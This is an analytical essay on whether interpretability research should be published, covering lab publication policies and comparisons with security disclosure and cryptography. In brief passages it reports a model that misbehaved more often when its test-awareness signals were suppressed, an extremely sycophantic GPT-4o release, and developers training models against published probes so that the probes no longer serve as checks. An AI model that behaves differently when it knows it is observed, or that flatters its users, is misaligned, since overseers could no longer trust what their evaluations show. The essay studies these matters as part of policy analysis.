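Whether publishing the probe does more good than harm depends on whether developers train models against it. If they train a model against the probe, it no longer provides independent evidence about that model. If this always eliminates the whole benefit, the expected benefit is 5 days multiplied by the chance that developers don't train against the probe. That falls below 1.5 days once the chance that they do exceeds 70%.

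For the general theory, *k* matters most. If capability researchers would have reached more than half of the gain anyway, the expected harm falls below 60 days and publishing becomes the better choice. This holds only if they would have reached it by trial and error, without the theory. If another safety team is about to publish the same theory, the benefit shrinks along with the harm, so the comparison hardly changes.

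The example also shows how concentrated the risk can be. If a field produces 99 routine circuits and one general theory, the circuits together cause about one day of expected harm, and the theory causes 72 days. A strict rule for every paper would therefore have large drawbacks and prevent very little harm.

Nobody knows the real values for a general theory to within a factor of ten, so a result as close as 60 to 72 can't settle whether publishing it would do more good than harm. The calculation is more useful for showing that someone with such a theory should find out how close engineers already are to the same gain, and how much of the safety benefit a trusted group could achieve without wider publication.

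### The 2023 premise, tested against later cases

Much of the reassurance in 2023 rested on Chan's observation that, as far as Chan knew, no advance credited to interpretability had contributed to state-of-the-art models or lasted at larger scale. The claim about state-of-the-art models was doubtful even then. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a new way to trace an image classifier's output back to its input, and used it to find the best-performing classifier on the ImageNet test at the time.

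Since 2023, several designs with some link to interpretability have lasted:

| Design | In large or widely used systems? | Did the finding come before the design? | Would the gain probably have come anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3 layer | No | Yes | Does not apply |
| Linear-attention hybrids | Yes, in Kimi and Qwen | Partly, through recall tests | Yes, perhaps months later |
| Keeping the first tokens in the cache | Yes, in software for running models | Yes | Yes, probably soon |
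| Gated attention | Yes, in Qwen and Kimi | Mostly not | Yes |
| Lookup tables for phrases | Yes, in Qwen and DeepSeek models | Yes, as part of the rationale | Yes, at about the same time |

The claim that nothing inspired by interpretability lasts is therefore no longer defensible, but the narrower claim that interpretability made little counterfactual difference has survived. In terms of the inequality, *p_c* has turned out higher than many people assumed in 2023, and *k* has stayed low.

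Chan expected such advances to fade because of the Bitter Lesson, the AI researcher Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods that use more computation tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. Potts answers that a design informed by interpretability doesn't have to build in human knowledge. For example, researchers studied how transformers represent each token's position, found the limits of the early method, and replaced it with one that handles much longer texts. Attention sinks led to similar changes, such as adding a gate, which is a small, general operation that the model learns to use during training.

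Potts lists many more successes than Chan, partly because of a broader definition of the field that includes informal, intuition-guided analysis of how networks behave. Under that definition, nearly every improvement in AI comes partly from interpretability, but a policy that restricted only mechanistic interpretability would not affect most of this work.

A warning from 2023 has not come true so far. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* passed on an argument from a conversation with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and others. The argument was that as models became more expensive, trying out changes would cost too much, so developers would turn to interpretability for ideas. Developers have instead kept testing changes on smaller models, as Alibaba did with its gates and Moonshot did with its mix of attention layers.

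### Views restated or changed in 2025 and 2026

Since then, the argument has moved from publishing papers to using interpretability in training. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026), evidently by Nanda, defends experiments with probes and similar tools during training. Nanda already thought in 2023 that interpretability-assisted training could easily help both capabilities and alignment, and that researchers needed to find out how well it worked. The 2026 post goes further, arguing that it is now hard to do clearly net-negative research in this area and that even someone aiming purely at capabilities would probably produce useful lessons about safety.

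In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (March 2026), Goodfire's founders again advised against using their training methods on frontier models for now. But they argued that AI was advancing so fast that researchers had to explore every possible path.

Potts, a researcher at Stanford, advises the field to achieve more concrete improvements to models and to diversify away from AI safety, because as of August 2025 Potts saw no clear safety success. For example, when a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, OpenAI noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, the fix did not require finding a circuit. In September 2025, Anthropic reported using interpretability in its pre-release assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which weakens Potts's complaint somewhat.

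A field that followed this advice would closely resemble the one Nanda hoped to avoid in 2023. Nanda's team has since moved towards measurable results too, although on safety problems. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises that change, arguing that researchers who judge methods by a metric keep the ones that improve it rather than the ones that produce understanding. If that's right, the change may also make acceleration more likely, because capability researchers can most easily use methods that reliably change a model's scores.

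Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rates the potential benefit much higher than Potts or Segerie do. He wrote in 2025 that many of the risks of generative AI come from its opacity and would be much easier to address if people could interpret the models. Amodei is describing what good interpretability would achieve, and Segerie's main objection was that current research is nowhere near that level.

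### How much weight expert opinion deserves

Hobbhahn and Chan asked people in the alignment community. Engineers who train frontier models would know more about whether interpretability papers help them, but many can't discuss their methods. Most participants also had something at stake. Interpretability researchers need publications for their careers, as Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledge, and Segerie was trying to draw people into governance.

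The opinions are also less independent than they look, because four discussions of acceleration probably refer to the same two papers. Hobbhahn and Chan's evidence for acceleration consisted of two capability papers. A commenter on Soares's post mentioned two recent papers from a single lab, and Segerie quoted that comment to support the claim that interpretability already helps capabilities. Wache's case study then discussed H3 and Hyena.

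Some of the guesses are also hard to reconcile with later measurements. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought publishing norms could change the speed of capability progress by around 10%, or about five weeks every year. For interpretability alone to speed up progress that much, the field would have to produce a saving as large as Hyena's roughly every year, even if it deserved all the credit for each one.

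Two participants came close to settling part of the disagreement with a survey. One believed that work by Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, would appear among the ten pieces that good machine learning engineers most often recommend for getting better at their job. The other offered an even bet that none of it would. The first wanted two-to-one odds because a place in the top ten is hard to get. The survey would show only what engineers read, but if they also reported which papers had changed a model they were building, it would provide the direct evidence from practitioners that the 2023 debate lacked.

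## Documents and reports on how labs and researchers decide what to publish

A researcher at an AI company rarely decides alone whether to publish a finding. The company has rules, which outsiders learn about from its statements, staff who talk to journalists, and published papers. The papers are the most solid evidence, but outsiders can't tell how many others a company held back.

### Four levels of publishing

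Publishing is a matter of degree. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan list four ways to share a finding, in order of growing effort and readership:

| Level | Who sees it | What it does for the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Private document or preprint | A small circle whom the researcher trusts to keep it confidential, usually without newcomers | Feedback from people likely to build on it |
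| Post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | Anyone, but probably a higher share of readers who care about alignment than at any other public venue | Little credit in traditional academia |
| Preprint on arXiv, a public server for papers | Researchers in every field of AI | Academics start to count it as research |
| Paper at a leading conference | A wider and more mixed readership | Reputation among academics |

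Hobbhahn and Chan recommend differential publishing, which means deciding how widely to share a finding based on what people could do with it. If it has high potential to advance capabilities, the researcher first shows it to a few trusted people and organisations, and if the potential is low, the researcher publishes it widely. They think limiting publication hinders alignment research less than it might seem to, because most of the direct benefit comes from a fairly small community working on similar problems.

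Their advice depends on the type of finding. Foundational insights into how networks work call for the most caution, since they can lead to major changes in architecture or training. Detection techniques such as probes seem less risky, and one more example of a known kind of circuit carries very little risk. Researchers apply this test themselves, and anyone who is unsure should ask someone more senior.

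Research can spread beyond its intended audience, though, because a researcher who posts on a forum for its sympathetic readers can't stop others from reading the post. Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data, spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

The advice on probes also doesn't consider that developers can train against a published test. For this reason, Hobbhahn and Chan warn elsewhere in the post about "leaking the alignment test set" and want to keep some tests in reserve. A probe might therefore be worth keeping private even if it doesn't speed up capabilities.

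In the comments, one participant raised the extreme case of a tool that explains every circuit in a network in easily understood terms, and asked whether it would be right to publish it. A commenter who otherwise favoured publishing called the case unclear. This commenter argued that the main reason to publish is to speed up interpretability research, which such a tool would already have more or less completed.

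### Anthropic: what it says and what it releases

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts the company's research into three areas. Capabilities research makes models better at any sort of task, and includes work that makes them more efficient or improves reinforcement learning. "Alignment capabilities" covers new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" studies whether models really are aligned, and includes mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic generally doesn't publish capabilities research, because it does "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

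The problem is that this scheme sorts research by purpose, so a finding about attention counts as alignment science even if someone else can use it to build a faster model. For example, *Core views* mentions, as a success of interpretability, a mechanism that seems to drive much of in-context learning. This mechanism is the induction head. About three months before *Core views* appeared, Fu and colleagues had presented H3, which drew on the work on induction heads.

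A reader on LessWrong asked where Anthropic draws the line. Olah replied for the company in March 2023 that "We don't consider any research area to be blanket safe to publish". According to Olah, Anthropic looks at each release separately and weighs the expected safety benefit against the risk of acceleration. Difficult cases go through a formal infohazard review. (An information hazard, or infohazard, is a risk that arises from spreading true information.)

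This is close to what Hobbhahn and Chan recommend, and it is much better than a blanket rule for interpretability. But Olah declined to describe what Anthropic considers safe to publish, and thought a detailed discussion would be irresponsible. That makes some sense, because a list of worrying findings would show capability researchers where to look. Withholding the details also means outsiders can't check how Anthropic applies the test. In the comment, Olah doesn't say who conducts the review or whether a researcher can appeal the result.

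*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is for outsiders to infer why a lab publishes some things and not others. It presents a tool that displays what an attention head does across a wide range of text. Anthropic published the display code and instructions for connecting it to other models, but withheld some features its researchers had found useful. For example, the internal version lets a researcher type in any sentence to see where a head attends, and can rank all heads by how strongly they attend from one chosen token to another. The public demonstration covers every head in Gemma 3 1B, a small open Google model, but only some of those in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

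Anthropic may have held these things back out of caution, to protect a commercial model, or because making an internal tool run elsewhere was too much work. Caution about acceleration seems the least likely reason for leaving out the features, because Luger and colleagues describe in detail what they found with them. In one test, they wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and wrongly placed all five in the same country. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the one city outside that country than to any of the other four. A competent engineer could rebuild the missing features for an open model.

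Any pressure from Anthropic would also affect which topics its interpretability team picks, long before anyone reviews a paper. Two commenters on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, both guessing from outside the company, disagreed about how strong that pressure is. One suspected substantial pressure to produce insights that help the rest of Anthropic with capabilities, mostly because people like to do work that excites their colleagues. The other thought the team chose its directions almost freely and that the company influenced it mainly through hiring and culture.

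The 2023 policy may also be out of date. *Core views* says Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and held it back until the gap to the public state of the art had narrowed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the complaint that Anthropic's leaders let early investors and staff believe the company wouldn't push the frontier. Anthropic later released models such as Claude 3 Opus, which it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. The complaint is about releasing models, and Anthropic may still follow its rule on capability papers. But Anthropic has since become a publicly traded company and one of the leading developers. Withholding efficiency research now protects a valuable business as well as slowing its rivals, whatever the original reason was.

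### Google DeepMind: embargoes and approvals

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, reports that researchers needed several approvals before they could publish and that some papers had to wait six months. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* adds that the wait applies to content the company considers strategic.

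ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* lists the kinds of papers that DeepMind reportedly stopped altogether. Some contained sensitive information about the Gemini models, and others made Gemini look worse than its competitors. In a few cases, DeepMind blocked papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems to avoid seeming hostile. A person close to DeepMind disputed this point to the *Financial Times* and said DeepMind routinely publishes such work after giving the affected company time to fix the flaw.

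The scientists attributed the change to competition and reputation, and DeepMind didn't really contradict them. It acknowledged that the policy had changed, pointed out that it still shares a lot of research, and described a balance between advancing research and its strategic and competitive interests. Nobody in these accounts mentions the danger of speeding up AI as a reason for the embargo.

An embargo can slow AI down whatever its purpose, though. If no one else makes the same discovery, a six-month wait delays everyone outside DeepMind by six months, including safety researchers. DeepMind itself can use the finding during that time.

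There is no sign of an appeal process. Some researchers reportedly left because of the restrictions. One told the newspaper, "If you're not allowed to publish, that's a career killer for a researcher". Another couldn't imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper today. Google published that paper in 2017, and its competitors built their language models on it.

In January 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said that because of commercial pressure, some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore" (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He called this a shame but understandable, and added that slower progress might be a good thing.

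People at the top labs had usually told Albergotti that secrecy makes no difference, because researchers change jobs so often that the labs might as well publish. If they are right, a competitor learns of an unpublished finding as soon as it hires someone who knows it. Hassabis evidently thinks secrecy slows the field, but didn't estimate by how much.

DeepMind's interpretability team kept publishing despite the restrictions. Smith and colleagues' negative results on sparse autoencoders appeared days before the *Financial Times* story, though they were poor publicity for a method DeepMind had invested in. Nanda and colleagues explained the team's new strategy later that year, and in 2026 Kramár and colleagues described probes built for Gemini. The restrictions may still have stopped particular papers about how Gemini works.

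More recent reports suggest that commercial pressure has grown. In August 2026, Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Current and former staff told Fortune (2026) that DeepMind had become more tightly organised around improving and selling Gemini, and some researchers felt this was displacing open-ended science. Neither report describes DeepMind's current rules for publishing papers.

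DeepMind's record on model cards, which are short reports on a model's abilities and safety tests, shows why a stated policy isn't enough. In early April 2025, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming", though the model was already available. A week later, DeepMind still hadn't published it. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, Nolan (2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter that August accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. Journalists could notice the missing card because they knew to expect it, but no one outside DeepMind would notice a missing interpretability paper.

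### OpenAI, from GPT-2 to the present

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is the best-known experiment in holding back AI research. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model for spam and disinformation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had worked with outside researchers on possible misuse and found no strong evidence of it.

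OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2 model in 2019 because it was concerned about misuse, not about speeding up AI capabilities. It described from the start how it had built the model and withheld mainly the finished weights and the training data. This delayed replication only for a limited time. Two computer science graduates from Brown University released their own version of the full-size model in August, more than two months before OpenAI did. Connor Leahy, then a student, also tried to replicate the model but decided not to release his version after discussing the risks with OpenAI.

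OpenAI's eventual release of GPT-2 was very useful for interpretability and gave safety researchers one of their standard test models. GPT-2 was small enough for academics to run and similar enough to later models to be worth studying. Work on it led to the logit lens in 2020, and researchers were still using it to explain attention sinks in 2026.

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it left out the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

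OpenAI still publishes some interpretability research, model details and results, but not enough for outsiders to repeat the work on the most important models. In 2024 it described training sparse autoencoders on GPT-4, and released the code and autoencoders for open models. It didn't release the GPT-4 autoencoders, which would have been of little use to outsiders without the model's activations. OpenAI also published the architecture of its gpt-oss models, including the sink term in the softmax, but not the experiments that led to it. Pachocki published perplexity figures for 13 models in November 2026, but OpenAI kept the test data private.

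Less is known about who makes these decisions. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 after advising it on readiness for advanced AI, wrote that the company's high profile had made it hard to publish on every topic that seemed important. He considered some limits reasonable for a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules.

A study led by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis gives a rough idea of how little AI start-ups publish. It covered all 317 private AI companies that had been worth over a billion dollars at some point up to 2025, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report. More than half had never produced a paper with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author. OpenAI received nearly 40% of all citations in the data, but only 8 of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more such papers.

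The study counted journal articles, conference papers and preprints but not blog posts, so it is a poor guide to interpretability, where Anthropic publishes most of its work on its own website. The study also can't explain why companies publish so little. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, offers a commercial explanation. A drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, whereas AI companies usually gain little by disclosing a technical advance. Google, for example, patented parts of the transformer, but nobody paid Google for it.

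### Meta and the Chinese labs

For years, Meta was the main American company giving away large language models. It released the weights of its Llama models starting in 2023 and described the training of Llama 3 in a long technical paper. In July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that stronger models would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. That October, The Information reported that Meta had added another layer of review for papers from its research lab, FAIR, which upset some staff. By then Meta had also spent heavily on catching up with OpenAI and Google, so its business also needed a more cautious policy.

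The Chinese labs now publish the most about how large commercial models work. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek have released weights and comparisons between designs, such as Alibaba's tests of more than 30 attention gates and Moonshot's tests of different mixes of linear and full attention. Alibaba also reported an idea that looked good at first but later failed. The Chinese labs are less open about training data, which may matter more for capabilities than architecture does, as Patel and Han's measurements suggest.

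They have business reasons for being open. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, argued in a 2024 interview that the advantage of keeping a technology closed doesn't last, and that publishing helps a company attract talented people. None of the three appears to have a public rule for when a design would speed up AI too much to release.

A lab that withholds a finding can delay the field only until another lab makes the same discovery and publishes it. If an American lab had discovered in 2024 that a gate on the attention output improves training, and had kept this secret to avoid speeding up capabilities, Alibaba's 2025 paper on the same finding would have ended the delay after about a year. The delay lasts longest for findings that require something only a few labs have, such as the activations of a frontier model.

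### Two groups that chose secrecy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that studies how to align very advanced AI. In 2018 Soares, who then led it, announced that research in its new programmes would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep a result private unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. Some of its older theoretical work stayed public.

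MIRI kept research private partly because it feared advancing capabilities, and partly because it thought its researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to ask whether each idea was safe to share. It acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder to recruit people and get feedback, and that donors would have to take more on trust.

At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the new research had largely failed and that its leaders had too little hope in it to keep it as their main effort. In 2024 it announced that it would concentrate on policy and public communication. MIRI has never published most of the secret work, which may have included something dangerous or nothing that anyone could have misused. Publishing it might also have let outside critics find the problems sooner. In 2023, Soares still favoured closed research, but wanted a network in which several organisations would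 share results.

Conjecture, a London start-up that Leahy co-founded, published a more detailed policy in July 2022. It put every project into one of three tiers. Employees could share secret information only with named individuals, private information only with named groups, and public information with anyone. The company's leaders kept control over the most sensitive projects. The policy was meant to avoid speeding up progress towards advanced AI, and Conjecture published it partly in the hope that other organisations would adopt something similar.

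Despite the policy, Conjecture's interpretability researchers published a good deal. In December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted early results on the Alignment Forum that showed how a sparse autoencoder might pull features out of superposition. Within a year, other researchers, including a team at Anthropic, had applied the technique to language models, and it became one of the field's main tools. Hobbhahn and Chan later advised the most caution for foundational ideas of this kind. Nothing so far suggests that sparse autoencoders sped up capabilities much, and much safety research has used them.

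In 2023 Conjecture turned from interpretability to an approach it called cognitive emulation. Sharkey left and co-founded the safety organisation Apollo Research with Hobbhahn. Conjecture also planned to make money from its technology, so its secret tier could have protected its products as well as the public. MIRI had nothing to sell, but a nonprofit can still benefit from secrecy because its donors can't easily judge research they never see.

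### Research on models that stay inside the labs

In 2026 the debate inside the largest companies shifted from whether to publish papers to whether to release models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with these discussions. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

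Such a policy would also restrict interpretability research, even if it had no rule about publishing papers. Researchers need a model's weights or activations to study its mechanisms, so only the company's staff and a few invited outsiders could do the work. Other teams couldn't check a published result and might not be able to tell whether it applied to any model they could use.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Similarly, if a lab discovers how to make training cheaper and keeps the finding secret, it can still use it to build stronger models. If that lab is already in the lead, secrecy may slow the field as a whole but hardly slow work on the most advanced system. To prevent any acceleration, the lab would also have to avoid using the finding. Soares asked for this kind of commitment in 2023, but no frontier lab has publicly made it.

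Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to invite outside evaluators, and the negotiations show how the companies treat sensitive findings. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for evaluators to have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. They worried that people working inside one lab would take trade secrets to another. Possible safeguards included having lab employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

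*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict control on 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. New firms must submit their reports for Anthropic's approval until they know its models better. OpenAI said it does not want to approve entire reports, although it usually removes confidential details. If the cuts are large, evaluators may disclose that OpenAI made them.

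These talks matter for interpretability because Goodfire is one of the four organisations that OpenAI chose to work inside the company. If Goodfire discovers how part of a frontier model works, the finding could reveal a risk and show competitors how OpenAI trains its models. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that findings that do both lead to arguments and redactions.

### Telling caution from commercial secrecy

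A lab that withholds a finding could be worried about acceleration, about its competitors, or about both. Often the two motives lead to the same decision, so the decision reveals nothing about them. To learn something, one has to look at findings for which they point in different directions:

| Finding | A lab that mainly fears acceleration | A lab that mainly protects its business |
|---|---|---|
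| A design change that makes training cheaper | Withholds it | Withholds it |
| One more circuit in a small, old model | Publishes it | Publishes it |
| A test on which the lab's own model does badly | Publishes it | Withholds it |
| A general theory of networks with no product in sight | Shares it privately | Publishes it, for prestige and recruitment |

Anthropic's rule against publishing capabilities research falls in the first row. It fits Anthropic's stated motive, but a company that cared only about profit would adopt the same rule.

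The third row is more useful. DeepMind reportedly blocked papers that made Gemini look bad, which is hard to explain as caution about acceleration. But Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. This was awkward to publish about a new product. It shows that commercial interest doesn't decide everything Anthropic publishes, though a company that presents itself as unusually careful may also gain from this candour.

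The induction-head papers probably belong in the fourth row, and Anthropic published them in 2021 and 2022. Its researchers may have judged that the risk of acceleration was low, or that the benefit to safety outweighed it. Olah's account of weighing each case is consistent with either. MIRI, which had no product to protect, kept comparable theoretical work private.

Labs sometimes withhold findings for public safety, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic discoveries in December 2026. No frontier lab has announced that it withheld an interpretability finding because publishing it would speed up AI. This may never have happened, or labs may consider even the announcement too revealing.

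Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires companies to publish their research findings. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. The RAISE Act will require published frameworks from January 2027. SB 53 lets developers redact parts of the required documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it also usefully requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why.

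Labs could do the same for research without revealing any findings. Each year, a lab could publish how many papers its staff submitted for review and how many it delayed or blocked because of competition, security or acceleration, with a separate count for each reason. It could also state who made the decisions and how many of them researchers contested. A lab could still list a commercial decision under the wrong reason, but its own researchers would know, and some of them would probably tell a journalist.

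## Comparison with computer security and cryptography

Interpretability researchers have no agreed procedure for handling findings that might do harm. Software security researchers have had one for decades, and cryptographers have argued with governments over publishing their research since the 1970s.

### Coordinated disclosure

A newly found flaw in a program is useful both to the company that can repair it and to criminals who could exploit it. Coordinated disclosure gives the company a head start:

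1. The finder sends a private report to the vendor (the company behind the software) or, for free software, to the volunteers who maintain it.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw, writes a patch and sends it to users.
3. The finder publishes the details after the patch is out or when a deadline passes.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of security flaws between finders and vendors, adopted a 45-day deadline for publishing them in October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000). The deadline remains in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. It publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. Before publishing, it may tell anyone it trusts who can help, including vendors whose products are unaffected.

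Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in software from Google and other companies, has stricter rules. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November that the team would publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The limit drops to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The remaining exceptions cover flaws that attackers are already using, flaws that are already public, cases where the vendor asks for earlier publication and, rarely, hardware flaws.

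Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), a public list of pending reports, includes a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on 30 October 2026. Ninety days later is 28 January 2027. The team sent this report two weeks before the rules changed. Under the old rule, a vendor that met the deadline got another 30 days for users to install the patch, so the two rules give different dates:

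| Apple releases a patch on | Details public under the old rule | Details public under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 28 January 2027 |
| 25 January 2027 | 24 February 2027 | 28 January 2027 |
| No patch by the deadline | 28 January 2027 | 28 January 2027 |

CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure deadline would have expired on 14 December. Project Zero's public list gives only the vendor, the product and the dates. Willis (2025), who introduced the list, called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers".

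### Do deadlines speed up fixes?

For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019, since updated). By July 2025, the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a patch. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another released security updates twice as often.

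These figures come from the team that enforces the deadlines, and there is no comparison group, so vendors may have been getting faster anyway. Google Project Zero concedes that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the gain may come from delaying other repairs.

More independent evidence comes from a 2010 study of vendors' patching records by the economist Ashish Arora and colleagues. They estimated that a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public. Deadlines work by threatening publication, so they plausibly speed up fixes too, though the researchers didn't test this directly.

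### The backlog of 2026

The procedure assumes that people find flaws slowly enough for others to repair them. That stopped being true in 2026. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which the company and its partners use its models to search important software for flaws. Openwall (2026) quoted Anthropic's early totals for open-source projects, and the dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026) gives later ones:

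| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458 reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. Anthropic sent 3,225 of those reports without an outside security firm's review and warns that they may include false alarms, which won't need a patch.

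Checking is also slow. Anthropic reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its models had produced over 29,000 possible flaws by October, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. The new service sends findings directly to maintainers who sign up, which moves some of the checking to them. In one example from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and were still assessing nine.

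VulnCheck, a security company, also counted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger, a separate list of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the company found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The ledger had gained almost 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

The ledger lists 217 fixes, while the dashboard lists 629. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) describes a similar gap that VulnCheck's researcher had found two months earlier. Anthropic waits some weeks after a patch before sharing full details, so the ledger may lag behind. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the figures, accepts only part of VulnCheck's criticism and points out that neither count includes repairs that Glasswing's partners make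 to their own software.

Garrity also noticed that the ledger's duplicates had jumped from 2 to 1,670, and took this as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic explained in *About this dashboard* (2026) that many of the duplicates repeated its own findings.

Rediscovery is probably increasing, though. Anthropic reports seeing more of it in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), but gives no figure. Starting in January 2027, the company will cut its own disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others.

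Project Zero is shortening its deadlines even though repairs are falling behind, because secrecy protects users only until an attacker finds the same flaw. If another AI model is likely to find it within weeks, keeping it secret for three months achieves little. Silvanovich adds that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, which is why Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. Vendors warned that an immediate cut would expose users to attacks on unfixed flaws, so Project Zero is making the change in stages.

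Disclosure deadlines also depend on whoever has to enforce them. Anthropic admitted in November that it had kept some serious flaws private beyond its own 90-day limit, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's plan for AI-found flaws lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

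Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious research on codes, and they did it in secret. The American agency responsible was the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks foreign codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The next year three researchers at MIT invented RSA, a public-key system that is still in use. The NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break, and that open research would reveal its methods.

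In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, an association of engineers, warning that presenting work on codes at a coming conference could break the law on arms exports, which covered encryption. The NSA said Meyer had acted alone. Stanford's lawyers thought the students in Hellman's group should not take the risk, so Hellman presented their papers while two of them, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, stood beside him. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device that the computer scientist George Davida had applied to patent. Davida protested publicly, and the government soon lifted the order.

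Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, then sought an agreement with the universities. The American Council on Education convened a study group, which proposed a voluntary review in 1981. Authors would send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency would request changes and explain them as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, only two of whom the NSA would appoint. The committee could only advise, so the author would be free to publish anyway. Davida, a member of the study group, dissented and argued that cryptography needed no restraints.

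Many researchers submitted papers for review, and by most accounts the NSA requested few changes. But the review had no authority over anyone who didn't take part, including researchers abroad. It seems to have faded away during the 1980s as the field grew, without a formal decision to end it.

Such restraints had become weak by 1989. Merkle, by then at Xerox, had written a paper on fast encryption in software, which Xerox withheld after the NSA objected. A copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online that year.

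### How long secret discoveries stayed secret

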